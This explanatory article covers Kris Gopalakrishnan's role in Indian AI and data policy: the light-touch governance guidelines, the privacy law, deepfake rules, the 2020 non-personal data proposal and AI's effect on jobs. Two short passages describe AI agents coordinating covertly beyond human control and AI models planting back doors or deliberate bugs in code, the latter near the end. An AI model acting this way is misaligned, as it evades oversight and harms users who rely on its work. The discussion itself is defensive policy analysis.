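# Kris Gopalakrishnan on AI regulation, responsible AI and risks to society

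## Gopalakrishnan's roles and the Indian government's approach to AI rules

Senapathy "Kris" Gopalakrishnan (born 1955) is an Indian businessman and a co-founder of Infosys, a software and outsourcing company based in Bengaluru. He was its chief executive from 2007 to 2011 and its vice chairman until 2014. In September 2019 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads AI policy in India, made him chair of an expert committee that later proposed a law on non-personal data. He has also spoken about AI in interviews and at industry forums since at least 2018.

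Some of Gopalakrishnan's roles give him a commercial stake in how India regulates AI. The most direct is his role as chair of Axilor Ventures, which invests in start-ups. Start-ups have small budgets for compliance, and they gain when rules open up data that larger rivals hold. He also has an interest in Infosys, which sells AI services. His executive role there ended in 2014, but his family has remained among the promoter shareholders, as Indian company filings call the founders' group. Strict rules could hurt or help Infosys, since they slow some projects and create consulting work on others. His other two relevant posts bring influence more than income. As president of the Confederation of Indian Industry in 2013–14, he spoke for business as a whole, and as chair of Karnataka's Vision Group on IT and Electronics, he advises the government of the state where much of the industry is based.

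### Two kinds of rule, two kinds of data

Light-touch regulation means relying on existing laws, voluntary guidelines and self-regulation, and adding new binding rules only where a harm requires them. Under India's current AI guidelines, for instance, companies should publish reports on the risks their systems pose to people in India, but the law doesn't require them to. A binding rule is a legal duty that a regulator or court can enforce. For example, since February 2026 online platforms in India have had to take down AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. A platform that ignores the deadline can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

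The three-hour rule is compatible with a light-touch policy because it addresses a particular harm. Such a policy leaves out general duties on AI developers, set in advance by category of risk, like those in the European Union's AI Act.

Personal data is data that relates to an identifiable person. A hospital's note that a named patient has diabetes is one example. Non-personal data includes data that was never about particular people, such as rainfall readings, and anonymised data, such as hospital records with the identities removed. It can be hard to tell whether records are truly anonymised, because an age, a village and a rare diagnosis may together still identify one patient. The distinction matters for AI because developers want both personal and non-personal data for training, while India's privacy statute protects only personal data.

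### The government's case for a light touch

MeitY set out its reasoning most fully in Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a non-binding framework. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the drafting committee, which worked from an earlier draft and more than 2,500 public submissions. Kris Gopalakrishnan was not on it. (The membership list does include a Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, a manager at IndiaAI, the government's AI programme.)

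AI is a general-purpose technology, and the harm it does depends on where it is used. Ravindran's committee therefore wants each sector's regulator to govern AI applications and the state to leave the underlying technology alone. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, would deal with AI in lending. In one of the committee's own cases, software that reads medical scans could also reveal the sex of a foetus, which in India could enable unlawful sex selection. A rule aimed at the model would burden every hospital that uses it to look for disease. The committee proposes instead to review the existing statute on prenatal diagnosis and close the gap there.

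On this view, existing law already covers many misuses of AI. Impersonating someone with a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that appear authentic) can fall under the Information Technology Act, 2000, and the criminal code. Training a model on personal data without consent falls under the privacy statute. At the launch, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, described the policy as "using existing legislation wherever possible," according to Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

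The Guidelines aim to build trust "without introducing burdensome regulations during the nascent stage of ecosystem development." In his foreword, Krishnan complains that a few global players hold most of the world's computing power, data and models. Together these points make the strongest economic argument for restraint, though the document does not quite connect them. The cost of a licence or a mandatory audit is largely fixed, so a large American company can afford it, while one of the four start-ups that the government was then funding to build Indian models might not. The government was meanwhile offering start-ups and researchers subsidised use of more than 38,000 graphics processors, and it would make little sense to spend public money lowering one barrier to entry while raising another through regulation.

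That argument is strong against licensing but weaker against duties that apply only above a certain size or capability, because those would fall mainly on the large foreign developers.

### The permission rule of March 2024

The government had briefly tried a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024, MeitY sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Founders and investors protested, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March, MeitY replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still asked companies to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable.

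The episode lasted two weeks, but it explains some of the later caution. An advisory is not a statute, and it was never clear what would happen to a company that went ahead without permission. The ministry also did not define "unreliable", which describes every language model to some degree. Ravindran's committee later advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions "unless deemed necessary". This advice rejects the 2024 approach as a default but still allows it.

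### The privacy law

The main binding law on data is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act), which Parliament passed in August 2023. An organisation that decides why and how to process someone's digital personal data must tell that person what it is collecting and why, and must have either consent or one of the "legitimate uses" the Act lists. It must keep the data secure, report breaches to the Data Protection Board and the people affected, and erase the data once the purpose is served unless another law requires the organisation to keep it. People can ask to see, correct and delete the data an organisation holds on them. The largest penalty, for failing to take reasonable security measures, is ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees).

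Two gaps in the Act affect AI. The central government can exempt any state body on grounds that include national security and public order, so an exempted agency could use face recognition on the public without owing these duties. The Act also does not cover personal data that people have themselves made public, which includes much of what developers scrape from the web. Ravindran and colleagues list the scope of this second exemption among the open questions, along with the more basic question of whether a rule that limits data to a stated purpose is at all compatible with how modern AI systems work.

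The Act has also been slow to take effect. It needed rules before it could operate, and the government announced them only on 14 November 2025, according to Digital India, the ministry's programme site. The provisions on the Data Protection Board applied at once, those on consent managers (intermediaries through which people give and withdraw consent) follow after a year, and the main duties on companies start after eighteen months, in May 2027. This delay weakens the claim that existing law is enough. When the drafters cited the DPDP Act as the answer to training on data without consent, nobody could yet enforce it, and on the notified timetable a company still faces no penalty under its main provisions in December 2026.

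### What the Guidelines contain

The Guidelines rest on seven principles adapted from a Reserve Bank committee on AI in finance: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandability by design, and a combined principle of safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these would fit in any country's AI strategy. The third is the distinctive one because it puts responsible innovation before cautionary restraint, other things being equal.

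The drafters proposed a small governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise it, and a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, which tests systems and drafts standards. The government has since set up a version of this. MeitY announced an AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, from the ministry's e-governance division, NeGD, describes the group as the central mechanism for developing and coordinating AI policy. The drafters had suggested the government's principal scientific adviser as chair, but the post went to Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister. The body that coordinates the regulators therefore answers to the minister who also promotes the industry. The government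 then set up the expert committee, according to Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*.

The rest of the scheme depends most on the incident database. Ravindran's committee wants a national system that draws on smaller databases run by regulators and other authorised bodies, all using a common format. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report harms confidentially and without threat of penalties. Officials would use the reports to learn which harms occur in India and how, then base risk categories and, later, rules on that evidence. The logic is sound, and aviation safety has long used a similar system, but airlines operate under binding safety rules and must report accidents. If reporting is purely voluntary, the companies with the most to hide will report the least, and a government that waits for evidence may mistake a lack of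 reports for a lack of harm. The committee scheduled the database for the medium term, behind several other tasks.

They favour a graded system of liability, in which responsibility depends on a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took. They also acknowledge a gap in current law. The IT Act protects "intermediaries" from liability for what others post, provided the intermediaries do not start the transmission, choose its recipient or alter the content. A chatbot composes its own answers, so this protection probably does not cover it, and the drafters ask for an amendment to clarify this.

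They treat loss of control over AI systems as a separate risk, and mention covert coordination between AI agents as one way it could happen. The remedies are human review at critical decision points and, where machines act too fast for that, automatic circuit breakers like those in financial trading. They would require such safeguards especially in critical infrastructure. They propose no tests or thresholds specifically for the most capable general-purpose models.

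They held that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed." They included "at this stage" deliberately. The action plan in the same document calls for the government to amend laws in the medium term and adopt new ones in the long term, as risks and capabilities emerge.

### Binding rules on deepfakes

The drafters treated deepfakes as an exception from the start, calling them "a growing menace to society" and wanting immediate action. Three months later, in February 2026, the government amended the Information Technology rules of 2021, which govern online platforms. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) summarises the amendment, which defines "synthetically-generated information" as audio or visual material that AI has created or altered so that it appears real. The definition excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith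 educational or design work. Platforms must remove such content within three hours of a flag from a court or competent authority. The general deadline had been 36 hours.

The amended rules also require platforms to label synthetic material and attach a lasting marker of its origin. The government has since proposed requiring the label to stay visible for the whole length of a video.

The removal rule demands speed because a fake video of a candidate or a bank chief does its damage in the first hours. But three hours leaves a platform almost no time to check whether a flag is right, and the flag may come from an official as well as from a judge. Platforms also risk much less by removing lawful satire than by leaving a real deepfake up. Labelling rules bind companies that comply, but someone making a deepfake for fraud can use software that adds no marker. Ravindran and colleagues acknowledged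 that malicious actors can get around such tools.

### The objection about enforcement

Outside these areas, the main objection to the light-touch approach is that nobody can enforce most of it. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased screening program may never learn that software made the decision. No general AI rule requires the employer to have the program audited, and there is no AI regulator to complain to. Existing law helps people who know they have been harmed and can prove how, both of which are harder when an AI system is involved.

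The government acknowledges much of this. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a Press Information Bureau explainer issued just before that February's AI summit in New Delhi, says that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that it is unclear how liability is divided among developers, deployers and users, and that people often have no accessible way to complain.

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave the official reply in the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he said that the framework is proportionate to risk and that sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement within their mandates. He confirmed that the framework creates no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and said that India did not yet need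 a law covering all sectors. The drafters also answered that voluntary measures are a first stage and that regulators can make some of them mandatory as the industry matures.

The reply is convincing for banking, where the Reserve Bank can inspect and punish, but weak elsewhere. The claim that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment" of high-risk systems is hard to reconcile with a non-binding text. Any restriction has to come from another law, and in hiring or private tutoring it is not obvious which law would apply. The promise to make voluntary measures mandatory later has more force, but it includes no trigger for doing so, such as a number of incidents or a level of capability.

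### Towards an AI law

Within months the government began to consider a new legal framework for AI. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that by late April 2026 the new governance group was preparing to argue for a single framework covering AI companies, including the developers of large language models. In June Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that the IT law long predated the rise of AI and that a new framework might be necessary. On 3 July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer, but he would not give a date. At the launch of the Guidelines eight months earlier, he had stressed the use of existing law.

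Later that month, he cited a change in the United States as part of his explanation. The country had been the most vocal opponent of regulating AI, he said, but was now regulating access to certain frontier models (the most capable ones). He still wanted rules that would not stifle innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

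Vaishnaw made the change official on 8 October. He promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for future regulation. Safety would be its most important subject, and it would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm to users. He kept much of the older policy in the same speech, saying that law alone cannot regulate AI, that technical safeguards have to work alongside it, and that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility", as The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) quotes him. On 23 October he went further and said that AI's risks now warrant a law. He also urged the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he set out no draft obligations and did not explain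 why the government had changed its mind since December. The Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi (2026) also reported that consultations on an AI law would start within weeks.

The paper missed its deadline. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that it was still delayed on 6 December 2026, and that the ministry attributed this to developments in advanced AI models. The article places the delay in the context of global concern over AI and encryption. The ministry's explanation suggests it is reconsidering how to treat the most capable models, for which the Guidelines offered little beyond human oversight and further study. For now, developers of these models face the same law in India as everyone else: the IT Act, the deepfake rules, any sector regulator's requirements and, from May 2027, the main duties of the DPDP Act.

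## The 2020 proposal for a law on non-personal data

In 2020 the committee that Gopalakrishnan chaired proposed a law requiring companies and public bodies to share some of their non-personal data. It is the most detailed regulatory proposal that bears his name. The committee considered leaving regulation of the sharing to businesses themselves or to existing regulators, but decided that India needed a new national law and a separate regulator.

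The committee released a draft on 12 July 2020 and received more than 1,500 comments. It responded with a revision dated 16 December, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020). The committee's eight members included Debjani Ghosh, president of the software industry body NASSCOM, and Parminder Jeet Singh of the civil-society group IT for Change, as well as a technology entrepreneur, a computer scientist and three officials. The text attributes no clause to any one member, and the personal views of Gopalakrishnan, the chair, appear only in what he told reporters about the July draft.

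### The committee's case for regulation

The committee argued that a few companies had gathered so much data that newcomers could not catch up. It cited estimates that Google and Facebook together controlled about 60% of internet advertising in the United States, and that America accounted for 73% of the world's 70 largest platforms by market value. It feared that in a market as large as India's, such companies would gain too much bargaining power over citizens, start-ups and even the government.

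Those figures show that digital markets are concentrated, but they don't show that data is the reason. The committee's most direct evidence came from speech recognition, where researchers had found that using five times as much recorded speech cut the word error rate by 10% or more. If that cut is proportional, a 10% cut means that a rival with a fifth of the data would make about 11% more errors, which is a handicap but hardly gives the larger firm the "unbeatable" advantage the committee described.

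The argument about public benefit is stronger. Many organisations can use the same data without using it up, so a dataset kept on one company's servers may be wasted. In one of the committee's examples, a trustee combines road readings from car makers' sensors with public traffic data, and a start-up uses the result to recommend safer routes. To plan services, governments also need information that only private companies hold.

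The committee's other concern was harm to groups. Anonymised data can reveal facts about a community that others can use to exploit or discriminate against its members, even if it names none of them. For instance, an insurer that learned of a high rate of diabetes in one district could raise premiums for everyone there. Privacy law would offer those residents little help, because the insurer would not have used anyone's personal data. The committee called collective privacy an emerging concept and left its definition for later.

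### The July draft and Gopalakrishnan's defence

The July draft contained the broader duty to share. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, any organisation could request data for sovereign purposes such as national security, public-interest purposes such as policymaking, or economic purposes such as fairer competition. Companies would have to hand over raw data free of charge, but could charge a fair price for data to which they had added significant value. They would not have to share their algorithms. If a company refused a request, the new regulator would decide.

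At a press conference on 23 July 2020, Gopalakrishnan confirmed that companies would have to share raw data "even if it is a request from the competition", PTI reported. He made an exception for unfair requests and attempts to take advantage of the rules. He justified the requirement by saying that raw non-personal data "is about community", whereas companies could charge for data they had processed. He also argued that sharing would "create a larger pie", since multinationals would gain access to data from the government and communities in return.

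The larger-pie argument works for existing data but is weaker for data not yet collected, because a company has less reason to pay for collecting data if it must give the raw results to its rivals. Consultants from Koan Advisory, a technology policy firm, also questioned the premise that raw data is a company's least valuable asset. They pointed out in ThePrint's *Indian govt took first step to unlock value of non-personal data* that the value of raw data depends on the market and on what competitors already know.

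Gopalakrishnan was less specific about the government's own access to data. "In a democracy, we will have to look at how to manage this," he said, according to The Quint's *Share Raw Data With Competitors, Govt to Spur Growth* (2020). He added that the basic assumption had to be that the government "always works with best interests". When The Quint asked about the lack of structures to regulate that access, he replied that "the focus is on driving maximum benefit from the data." This does not answer the concern, since legal limits on the state exist to protect people when that assumption is wrong.

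### What the committee changed

The December revision narrowed the duty considerably.

| | July draft | December revision |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from competitors | Companies must share raw data if the request is legitimate | No direct duty; competitors can apply for shared "high-value datasets" |
| What companies must provide | Raw data free, processed data at a fair price | Selected raw fields and aggregates, but no complete datasets or inferences |
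| Who acts for a community | Usually a government body | A government body or a non-profit |
| Anonymising personal data | The person must consent | The person can opt out |
| IT services and cloud companies | No separate treatment | No duty to share their clients' data |

Most of these changes addressed objections from business. Organisations had told the committee that the scheme should not unduly raise their costs, particularly for compliance and intellectual property. The committee said it left exchanges between companies alone because companies already share data with each other. But that was just as true in July, so the objections probably influenced the decision more.

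The revision weakened the protection of individuals on consent. The committee listed consent for anonymised data among the ideas it had "retained", but it had reversed the default. Under the July draft, people would consent to anonymisation when they consented to the collection of their data, according to *Member Consultation*, a summary by DSCI, an industry body for data protection. Under the December version, a company could anonymise their data unless they objected, and an objection would not apply to data it had already anonymised.

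The exemption for IT services companies is reasonable, since the data belongs to their clients, who would still have to share it. The exemption also spared much of the core business of Infosys, in which Gopalakrishnan's family holds shares, and of other software companies that NASSCOM represents. There is no evidence that the family's shareholding or NASSCOM's interests led to the change.

### How the revised scheme would have worked

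Data custodians, the companies and public bodies that collect and hold data, would have to share it with a data trustee rather than directly with start-ups. The trustee would have to be a government body or a non-profit. It would request the data and use it to build a high-value dataset, one that benefits a community at large and that the trustee shares as a public good. The committee suggested the health ministry as trustee for data on diabetes, and a residents' group in Whitefield, a part of Bengaluru, for data on the area's solid waste.

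The proposed regulator, the Non-Personal Data Authority, would set the tests for becoming a trustee. Applicants would have to show a public benefit, the technical capacity to run the dataset and interest from a minimum number of community organisations. The trustee would then ask all the major custodians in the field for the same specific information. A custodian could charge for preparing the data but not for collecting it. If a custodian refused the request, the authority would settle the dispute. The committee proposed no penalty for defying the authority's decision, which is odd because the scheme was meant to be enforceable.

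Any organisation registered in India could apply to the trustee for access, for a nominal fee. Individuals could not.

Trustees would first need to know what data existed, so the committee proposed a register of "data businesses". The term covers any organisation that handles data, including banks, universities and government departments, but only those above a certain size would have to register. The committee left the threshold to the authority and suggested measures such as revenue and number of customers. Registration would happen once and would not be a licence. The committee compared it to disclosures by drug and food companies. Businesses would describe what data they collect and where they store it. They would also submit the names of their data fields to a directory that Indian organisations could search but not download.

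### From a hospital to a start-up

Suppose a private hospital treats a woman for diabetes. When it takes her details, it must tell her that it may anonymise them and use them for other purposes, and she can opt out. If the hospital is large enough to register, the directory shows that it records age, weight and symptoms, but doesn't include any patient's data. The health ministry, as trustee of a diabetes dataset, finds the entry and asks this and other major hospitals for a few of those fields.

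The hospital then has to anonymise the records. One method the committee described is k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least *k* − 1 others. With *k* = 5, the hospital might replace exact ages with ten-year bands and villages with districts until at least five patients share each combination of age band and district. This may not be enough, because if all five patients in the woman's group have kidney damage, anyone who knows she is in the group learns her diagnosis. A stricter standard, l-diversity, requires some variety in the sensitive details within each group.

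The ministry adds the records to its dataset. The privacy bill then before Parliament treated health data as sensitive and required a copy to stay in India, so a copy of the anonymised records would have to stay there too. A start-up applies to the ministry, pays the fee and trains a model to predict which patients will develop complications. It can sell the model and keep its workings private, because the committee excluded companies' inferences from compulsory sharing. If someone later re-identifies the woman, privacy law applies to her data again.

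Neither the woman nor the hospital receives a share of the start-up's revenue. The committee said that the benefits of data should reach the communities that produce it, but under its mechanism they do so only indirectly, through better services and cheaper access to data.

### Objections and the committee's replies

**State access.** Udai Mehta of CUTS International, a consumer organisation, asked in The Quint's report whether government requests should have to meet tests of necessity, legality and proportionality. Rathi, Nair and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society, wanted the police to need a court's permission to access data. They also saw a conflict of interest, because a government body could request data and then make itself the trustee of that data.

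The committee replied in December that existing law covered requests for sovereign purposes and that it was proposing nothing new. It allowed non-profits to act as trustees, which makes a government monopoly less likely. PRS Legislative Research notes that the privacy bill let the central government order any entity to provide non-personal data. The committee advised removing this power from the bill, but wanted the new law to deal with the matter instead. The revision left the most serious objection largely unanswered, because it added none of the safeguards the critics had asked for. Officials would decide case by case how detailed the data should be, their requests would typically mix personal and non-personal data, and the new authority would have no say over whether a request was valid.

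Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and founder of the legal group SFLC.in, told The Quint she was surprised that the July draft had not discussed copyright or trade secrets law. Business Standard warned in an editorial that companies would lose their reason to invest if the government could take their data and sell it to a rival.

The committee compromised here by excluding trade secrets from sharing. It also added a legal analysis. Indian copyright law protects an original database but not the raw facts in it, so the committee thought a trustee could extract a few preset fields without infringing anyone's rights. It was less certain about trade secrets, for which India has no statute. It accepted that a secret compilation of data would qualify for protection, but doubted that this could stop the state from acquiring the data.

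A competitor could also still obtain valuable information indirectly. In the committee's transport example, ride-hailing companies give a trustee the start time, end time and location of journeys. Another ride-hailing company registered in India could apply for that dataset and learn where and when demand is highest. The Indian arm of a foreign platform could do the same. The committee recognised that large organisations under foreign control might become disproportionate users. That would undercut the aim of helping start-ups.

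The committee accepted that large collections of anonymised data can be de-anonymised, especially by combining several datasets. Business Standard gave the example of food-delivery data, which could identify people once someone had matched it with electoral rolls and telecom records. To address this risk, the committee proposed notice and an opt-out, and said custodians should have a duty to use the best anonymisation standards. Privacy law would again protect any data that was re-identified.

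The last of these takes effect only after the harm, when many organisations may already have copies. The committee also wanted to shield organisations from liability for weaknesses in their protection if they fixed them quickly and followed a standards-based approach, such as a self-audited annual compliance report. That encourages sharing but reduces the incentive to prevent mistakes. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, observe that generative AI tools are making re-identification increasingly feasible. They add that whether data is personal depends partly on who holds it, since a government with many other datasets can identify people whom an ordinary user could not.

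**Community rights.** Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said in The Quint that the draft "does nothing for community rights" despite its references to community data. Rathi and colleagues asked how a single trustee could represent a marginalised group whose interests differed from those of the majority. They also noted that data analysis creates new groups, whose members may not know they belong to them.

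The revised text gives trustees a duty of care and requires them to hear grievances. It also lets a community complain to the authority through a non-profit. But it defines a community as before, as any group of people with common interests and purposes who interact socially or economically. Residents of Whitefield can form an association, but people grouped by an algorithm for their shopping habits have no practical way to do so. The committee expected some of the details to be worked out in law over time. Nigam took a more favourable view in *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, arguing that the idea of such rights was worth keeping despite the gaps in the committee's version.

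### What became of the proposal

The government consulted on the revised report until 31 January 2021, and MyGov's *Share your inputs on Draft Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020) shows 704 submissions. The consultation did not lead to the law the committee wanted. For a time it seemed that a broader data protection law might also cover non-personal data, as Mondaq noted in 2022, but the DPDP Act left it out.

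In May 2022 MeitY published a draft *National Data Governance Framework Policy*, which still aimed to open up data but no longer required companies to share theirs, saying only that "Private entities will be encouraged to share such data." Government departments would have to list and classify their datasets, and a new India Data Management Office would set anonymisation standards and run a platform for researchers and start-ups. TimesTech's *National Data Governance Framework Policy* later described the policy as still "under finalization".

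The government has since concentrated on its own data. AIKosh, the national platform for datasets and models, combines government and non-government datasets, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. In May 2026 a committee of the government's most senior civil servants approved a framework under which every ministry and state is to adopt a data-sharing policy. MeitY's *Interoperable & Integrated Government Databases* describes the framework and lists a ban on re-identification among its safeguards, which the 2020 critics would have welcomed. Use of AIKosh appears uneven. The same page gives download figures up to August 2026 for only seven of the 36 states and union territories, and Telangana's 3,098 is by far the highest.

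Two ideas from 2020 have returned in voluntary form. In July 2026 Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said the government was considering a pilot of data trusts for particular sectors, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). In October MeitY issued a handbook on sharing data for AI training. Its method uses contracts and controlled computing environments to let institutions work together while keeping control of their data, Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) reports. This avoids much of the dispute over trade secrets, but a company that gains from keeping its data to itself can decline to take part.

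In 2020 Gopalakrishnan cited a forecast by NASSCOM and the consultancy McKinsey that data would become a $500 billion industry in India within five years. The government's draft of the new framework gives the same figure, but by 2030, for the potential value of opening up data for AI, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). The two estimates may measure different things, but neither is good evidence that compulsory sharing would have produced the money.

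India never enacted the duty to share. The committee had hoped that India would be the first country with a comprehensive law on non-personal data, but Mishra and Agarwal found in January 2026 that the European Union had taken the lead with binding laws, while India's framework still consisted largely of government policies. At the AI summit in New Delhi the following month, a panel discussed whether data sharing should become a statutory duty, according to Lokmat Times. For now, companies decide for themselves whether to share data. Gopalakrishnan was still calling for open anonymised health data in 2025.

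## What Gopalakrishnan has said about AI rules and AI's harms

Outside the committee, Gopalakrishnan has said little about rules for AI, and most of it concerns data. In July 2018 he told the news agency IANS that India's policies had to balance protecting people's privacy against promoting technology, according to the reporter's paraphrase in Business Standard's *India needs to reskill workforce for AI* (2018). Almost anyone could accept that position, because it leaves open which goal should take priority when, for example, a hospital wants to train a model on patients' records without asking them.

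At a Business Today summit in Bengaluru in October 2025, he called for robust data protection laws and for policies that protect citizens while encouraging innovation, as Oberoi reported in *From IT to AI* (2025). Parliament had passed the DPDP Act two years earlier, but the government did not announce the rules needed to operate it until sixteen days after Oberoi's report. Oberoi's paraphrase doesn't make clear whether he wanted stricter duties or simply wanted the existing Act to start working.

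In the same speech he urged India to promote open data, giving anonymised health records as the example. The idea goes back to his committee, but this time the reported version doesn't require hospitals to share records, so it is close to the government's current policy of encouraging sharing. The proposal is also in tension with the call for strong privacy law, because the DPDP Act doesn't cover anonymised records. The government's 2026 data-sharing framework bans re-identification, which is one way to pursue both aims.

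His third request was for "technology autonomy". He argued that India could not keep relying so heavily on foreign technology and capital, and should build its own data centres and clusters of graphics processors. The government was already subsidising processors for start-ups. It gained a stronger reason to go further in 2026, when a United States export-control directive made the American AI company Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government then began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

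That episode supports Gopalakrishnan's concern, since a foreign government had ordered an end to access to a product. It also shows a limit of his remedy. A data centre in Karnataka full of American-designed chips is still subject to American export controls when it needs new chips, and it is little use without a good model to run. He again warned against dependence on a single technology provider in late 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *Infosys Co-Founder Warns AI Could Push the Internet Into 'Dark Ages'*.

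In his reported remarks, Gopalakrishnan does not say whether he supports light-touch regulation or whether India needs a separate AI law. In December 2025, MeitY still planned to rely on existing laws, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025). Neither Gopalakrishnan's interests as an investor nor the binding duty his committee proposed in 2020 shows whether he agrees with that plan.

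His reported remarks also contain nothing on algorithmic bias, misinformation or deepfakes. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has said that misinformation and deepfakes are "attacking the foundation of our society", BestMediaInfo reports. Gopalakrishnan advises the government of Karnataka on technology, but that role doesn't show what he thinks of the state's proposed misinformation law.

### Jobs

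He has said much more about employment. In 2018 he warned that if India did not retrain its people for AI, "there will be social unrest because their jobs will become redundant." He expected many conventional jobs to disappear and many more to appear in related fields. Business Standard paraphrases him as saying that industry, universities and government shared responsibility for the retraining, which would start by adding AI to undergraduate courses. He also pointed out that robots had taken painting jobs in car plants but had spared workers from breathing in chemical paint.

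In the October 2025 speech he said that 5.5 million IT professionals would need retraining but, in Oberoi's account, did not say who would pay for it. He acknowledged that clerical workers would lose jobs and suggested that they could move into labelling data, checking AI models and automating business processes.

By February 2026, Gopalakrishnan's emphasis had shifted to reassurance about jobs. At the AI summit in New Delhi, he recalled that Indian workers had gone on strike in 1985 against computers in banks. He said banking had since become "probably 50 times, 100 times bigger" and its workforce had grown from around 11 lakh (1.1 million) to perhaps 30–40 lakh (3–4 million), though he stressed that the numbers were only indicative. He concluded that "the number of people employed will increase", according to Republic World's *Watch Out For The Next 5 Years* (2026).

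The later employment figure looks too high. Commercial banks employed fewer than 20 lakh people in the early 2020s, according to Reserve Bank of India statistics. He may have included co-operative banks, contractors and the agents who serve villages on banks' behalf, but without them the growth in jobs would be much smaller than he suggested.

Even on his own numbers, computers reduced the labour that banking needs. If the industry grew 50 to 100 times while its workforce roughly tripled, each employee ended up handling 14 to 37 times as much business, though inflation accounts for some of that if he measured size in rupees. Employment rose only because demand for banking grew even faster, in an economy that was expanding quickly and had opened the industry to new private banks.

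Whether AI will have the same effect therefore depends on whether demand grows as fast as productivity. In 2025 Gopalakrishnan said that AI could raise output two to five times for those who embraced it. If an industry's output per worker doubles over ten years, demand has to grow by about 7% a year to keep everyone employed, which is less than the 10–12% a year that his banking figures imply. If output per worker instead rises fivefold in five years, demand has to grow by 38% a year. Few industries sustain that for long, so the bank comparison offers little reassurance if productivity rises that fast.

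The two cases also differ in what other work people can move to. A clerk who lost ledger work to a computer in 1990 could move to selling loans or dealing with customers, which computers could not do then. AI can already do part of that work, so the new jobs have to be ones that AI does badly or that customers want a person to do. Gopalakrishnan's example of the typist, whose occupation disappeared while office work grew, has the same weakness.

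He also made a demographic argument, saying that India's population would start to fall in twenty years and that people would then ask, "can we get machines to replace people?" The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that India's population will grow until the early 2060s, to about 1.7 billion. A fertility rate below 2.1 children per woman, the threshold he cited, does not shrink a population immediately when an unusually large generation is still of childbearing age. He said the world's population was declining too, but the UN expects it to grow until the 2080s. He was right that China's population is already shrinking. Japan's is too, but the 25% he gave for it can only be a forecast, since the fall so far is a few per cent.

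Even if the decline began in 2046, as he predicted, an office worker who lost a job in 2030 would spend sixteen years in a country that still had plenty of workers. Machines may well fill a labour shortage in the 2060s, but that won't help the people they displace earlier. His 2018 warning was about those people, and it remains the better guide to policy.

Narayana Murthy, who founded Infosys with him, has been blunter about AI's current effect on jobs. In a December 2026 lecture, Murthy said that AI was increasingly replacing the routine coding, testing and documentation on which the software industry had built its workforce. He said the task was "to turn AI from a job eliminator into a job creator", according to Prokerala's *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator* (2026). Both men want retraining and new Indian products, but Murthy treats new jobs as something India has to create, while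 Gopalakrishnan spoke in February as though they would appear as they had in the past.

### Errors in AI-written code

At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, Gopalakrishnan said that coding was the first task AI had automated and that people could not yet fully trust the code it produced. Engineers should therefore retrain to review and certify code instead of writing it, according to a PTI report in Rediff's *AI Reshapes Software Engineering* (2026). The report lists hallucination, back doors and deliberate bugs as dangers.

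Hallucinations, back doors and deliberate bugs need different checks. A hallucination in code might be a call to a library function that does not exist, and an ordinary test will usually catch it because the program fails. A back door is a hidden way into a program, which can still pass every test of its normal functions. A deliberate bug is even harder to catch because whoever planted it has tried to make it look like a mistake or go unnoticed. It could come from an attacker who tampered with the model's training or from the model itself, and a reviewer who looks only for honest errors may miss it in either case.

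Gopalakrishnan proposed that employers could test whether graduate recruits understand programming by showing them an AI-written program and asking whether it is fit to deploy. He compared reviewing such code to peer review in doctoral education and said it takes deeper knowledge than generating code, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Impact On IT Jobs*.

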